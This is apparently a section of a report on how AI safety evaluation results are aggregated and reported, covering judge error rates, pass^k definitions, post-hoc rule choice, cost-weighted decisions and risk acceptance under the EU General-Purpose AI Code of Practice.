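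Small declines can also add up. If ten releases in a row are each half a point worse than the last, the final one is five points worse than the starting point. The Code exempts a model from some requirements if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general and risk-related abilities, within a negligible margin, and the developer must know of no difference likely to increase the risk materially. The reference model must either have undergone a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published, which makes a long chain of small declines less likely.

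No number of harmless samples rules out a catastrophe. By the 3/n bound, showing from experience alone that the yearly chance is below one in a million would take about three million years without a catastrophe. Some developers and researchers therefore propose safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. A safety case can include facts that sampling cannot provide, such as which equipment a model cannot access. But as *Open Problems* notes, safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks either, and relying on them may create a false sense of safety.

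Demanding proof that catastrophe is impossible before every release makes little sense if nobody can provide it. Developers can defend a weaker claim, such as that the chance of catastrophe over the next year is below a stated limit if certain assumptions hold. Testers can then look for violations of those assumptions. Hsu and colleagues use a similar approach for platforms on which bank staff build their own agents. Confidence in the platform's limits has to come from the design of its controls. Testers try to break those controls, and one counterexample disproves the claim that the limits hold.

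### Stacked rules and their order

An evaluation usually applies several rules in succession, and small errors can multiply. Suppose three judges check each of 50 pieces for five kinds of harm. That makes 750 checks per output, or 7,500 over ten tries. If each check has an independent false-positive rate of 0.01% and the evaluator uses any-of throughout, the false-alarm rates for harmless outputs are:

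one output: 1 − 0.9999⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 7.2%

at least one of ten outputs: 1 − 0.9999⁷⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 52.8%

To bring the second figure down to 1%, each check could be wrong only about once in 750,000. A majority vote among the judges also reduces false alarms, but by how much depends on when they vote:

| Procedure | Harmless outputs flagged | Prompts flagged over ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Any-of throughout | 7.2% | 52.8% |
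| Any-of within each judge's 250 checks, then a majority vote on the output | 0.18% | 1.8% |
| A majority vote on each piece and kind of harm, then any-of | 0.00075% | 0.0075% |

Voting on the whole output flags about 240 times as many harmless outputs as voting on each piece, because two judges can make unrelated mistakes about different pieces and still count as agreeing. But voting on each piece can miss more harm. If an output has three harmful pieces and each judge notices a different one, every judge flags the output, but no piece gets more than one vote.

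A sensible default is to deal with judges' mistakes before applying the rules that represent real events, such as an attacker keeping the best of ten tries. Otherwise the attacker gets credit for the judges' mistakes.

Averages and maximums also give different results in a different order. In this invented case, two assistants each produce two outputs:

| | Fraud score | Self-harm score | Higher of the two |
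|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant S, output 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Assistant S, output 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Assistant S, mean** | **0.4** | **0.4** | **0.8** |
| Assistant T, output 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Assistant T, output 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Assistant T, mean** | **0.6** | **0** | **0.6** |

S looks more dangerous by the mean of the maximums (0.8, against 0.6 for T), but T looks more dangerous by the maximum of the means (0.6, against 0.4 for S). The mean of the maximums is better for a claim about what users encounter, since every output from S contains a serious problem of some kind. The maximum of the means is better for a claim about neglected harms, because it picks out T's fraud problem, the worst result in any category. The mean of the maximums is never lower than the maximum of the means, because an output's maximum is at least as high as its score in any category.

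### Choosing the rule after seeing the results

An evaluator with three reasonable options for each of five aggregation steps (pieces, judges, categories, attempts and prompts) can score the same data in 243 ways. One who chooses among them after seeing the results can easily get the score they hoped for, even without intending to deceive.

Evaluators can also change the score by changing the judge's instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one judge model with 12 versions of its instructions, and the harmful-response rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Across the six models tested, the average range was 13.4 percentage points overall and 10.8 for rewordings that kept the same structure and framing.

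Some conclusions stay the same when the aggregation rule changes. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a benchmark of Korean cultural risks in text and images, compared four ways of using two judges, and the most and least vulnerable of its 12 models were the same under all four. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* ranked 13 models under many combinations of benchmark and judge. The highest- and lowest-ranked models mostly kept their places, while those in the middle moved much more. The choice of rule therefore matters most when buyers are choosing between closely ranked models, which is also when they most need help.

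Even if the ranking of models is stable across judges, whether a model passes a fixed limit can depend on the judge. In one part of *KSAFE-MM*, the average attack success rate was 33.1% with one judge alone and 24.0% with the other. If the limit were 30%, a model with the average rate would fail with the first judge and pass with the second.

The most direct remedy is to name the rule, the cut-offs and the number of attempts before testing. A fixed plan could stop evaluators from following up a failure nobody expected, so they should be free to try other rules as long as they label the results as exploratory. If an unplanned rule reveals a danger, that is a reason to run a new test, but evaluators should not use an unplanned rule to clear a system that failed under the planned one.

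Evaluators can also publish the individual verdicts so that readers can apply their own rules. Chouldechova and colleagues found that problems with attack success rates often cannot be corrected afterwards without very detailed records, so they had to run new experiments. A useful file would list the prompt, run, piece, category and judge for every verdict, including missing verdicts. It could use code numbers instead of the text to avoid spreading harmful answers or working attacks.

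Reporting scores under several rules helps readers who won't analyse the data themselves. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, gives the share of tasks with at least one success in three runs, the average success rate, and the share with three successes. Scores typically fall by a factor of two or three from the first figure to the last. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tests whether its ranking of agents by pass^3 depends on the cut-off for passing. The ranking changed little for cut-offs near the chosen 0.75, but raising it to 0.90 changed the order of roughly one in eight pairs of agents.

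Reports need to give the formula as well as the name of the rule. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 of Li and colleagues' 507 tasks, or 8.7%, but its published pass^20 is 11.75%. Li and colleagues estimated pass^20 by raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, which gives partial credit for tasks with 18 or 19 successes. When k equals the number of runs, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* counts only tasks that succeeded in every run.

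Uncertainty is missing even more often. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, in which only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### A single number or a full profile

garak's warning against relying on its own single score has support among researchers. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting capability, robustness and governance separately. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* keeps eight families of measures apart, and treats any combined score for a particular deployment as a new use of the test that needs its own validation. A hospital and a games company may reasonably want different trade-offs, and a single number imposes the same one on both.

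Yet buyers and regulators still have to decide whether to buy or act. If evaluators decline to combine the results, readers will do it themselves, often by looking at whichever figure comes first. These readers usually have less time and expertise than the evaluators, and nobody can check how they weighted the results.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, offer a way to reach a decision without averaging everything. Failures with a defensible price, such as a mistaken refund, count as costs:

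net value = value of correct answers − λ × (running costs + expected cost of priced failures)

Here λ converts costs into units of value. Each type of severe failure, such as a dangerous clinical error, has a maximum probability instead of a term in this sum, and a system must stay within every limit before its net value matters. Usefulness can therefore compensate for refund mistakes but not for a breach of a safety limit. The paper recommends showing results for a range of λ values when people disagree about λ, so that readers can see whether the ranking depends on it.

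Even without severe failures, the way of combining value and cost can reverse a ranking. The paper compares a system that answers 20% of requests correctly at one cent per request with another that answers 90% correctly at ten cents per request. If a correct answer is worth a dollar, value divided by cost is 20 for the first system and 9 for the second, but value minus cost is 19 cents per request for the first and 80 cents for the second. The second system is the better purchase, and the subtraction rule ranks it higher until λ, the weight on cost, reaches about 7.8.

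A yes-or-no decision based on published limits is more useful than a single score, because readers can see which limit a system failed and apply a stricter or looser one. The decision should also name the use and the period it covers. Hsu and colleagues' profiles have an expiry date and a list of changes, such as a model update or new tools, that cancel the claim or require a partial retest. A single score can still be useful for tracking one system on an unchanged test, where readers only need to notice that the result has changed.

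### Risk acceptance in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code already requires decisions of this kind. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code was published on 10 July 2025, and developers who sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, while xAI signed only the safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models.

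Before releasing such a model, a signatory must decide whether its systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, are acceptable. It must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the signatory must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached. The decision must include a safety margin in case testers failed to draw out an ability, safeguards stop working or the model improves later. If the risks are unacceptable, the signatory must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

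The Code also requires each risk and the overall risk to be acceptable, which amounts to an all-of rule, since one unacceptable risk is enough to stop a release. But it sets no numerical limit and gives no method for calculating the overall risk. Developers can express a risk as a word such as "moderate", as a matrix or as a probability, and they choose and justify their own criteria. Suppose a developer accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe from each of the four risks. The chance of at least one catastrophe could then be anywhere from 1% to 4%, and the developer has to decide whether 4% is acceptable too. *Open Problems* finds that existing frameworks mostly accept risks one at a time, often have no explicit criteria for the total, and often lack safety margins.

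Individual criteria can be vague as well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one framework that names two biology benchmarks for its preliminary tests but not the score that would cause concern. By contrast, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets an acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents that aviation companies have to meet. Experts at a meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) favoured numerical risk tiers like those in aviation and nuclear safety, with systematic qualitative analysis where numbers do not work.

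The Code makes aggregation easier to check. Developers must tell the EU's AI Office how they scored each relevant evaluation and supply at least five random samples of its inputs and outputs. Five samples can show what a test was like, but they are far too few to recalculate a score. If 2% of outputs are harmful, five random samples will include none about 90% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.
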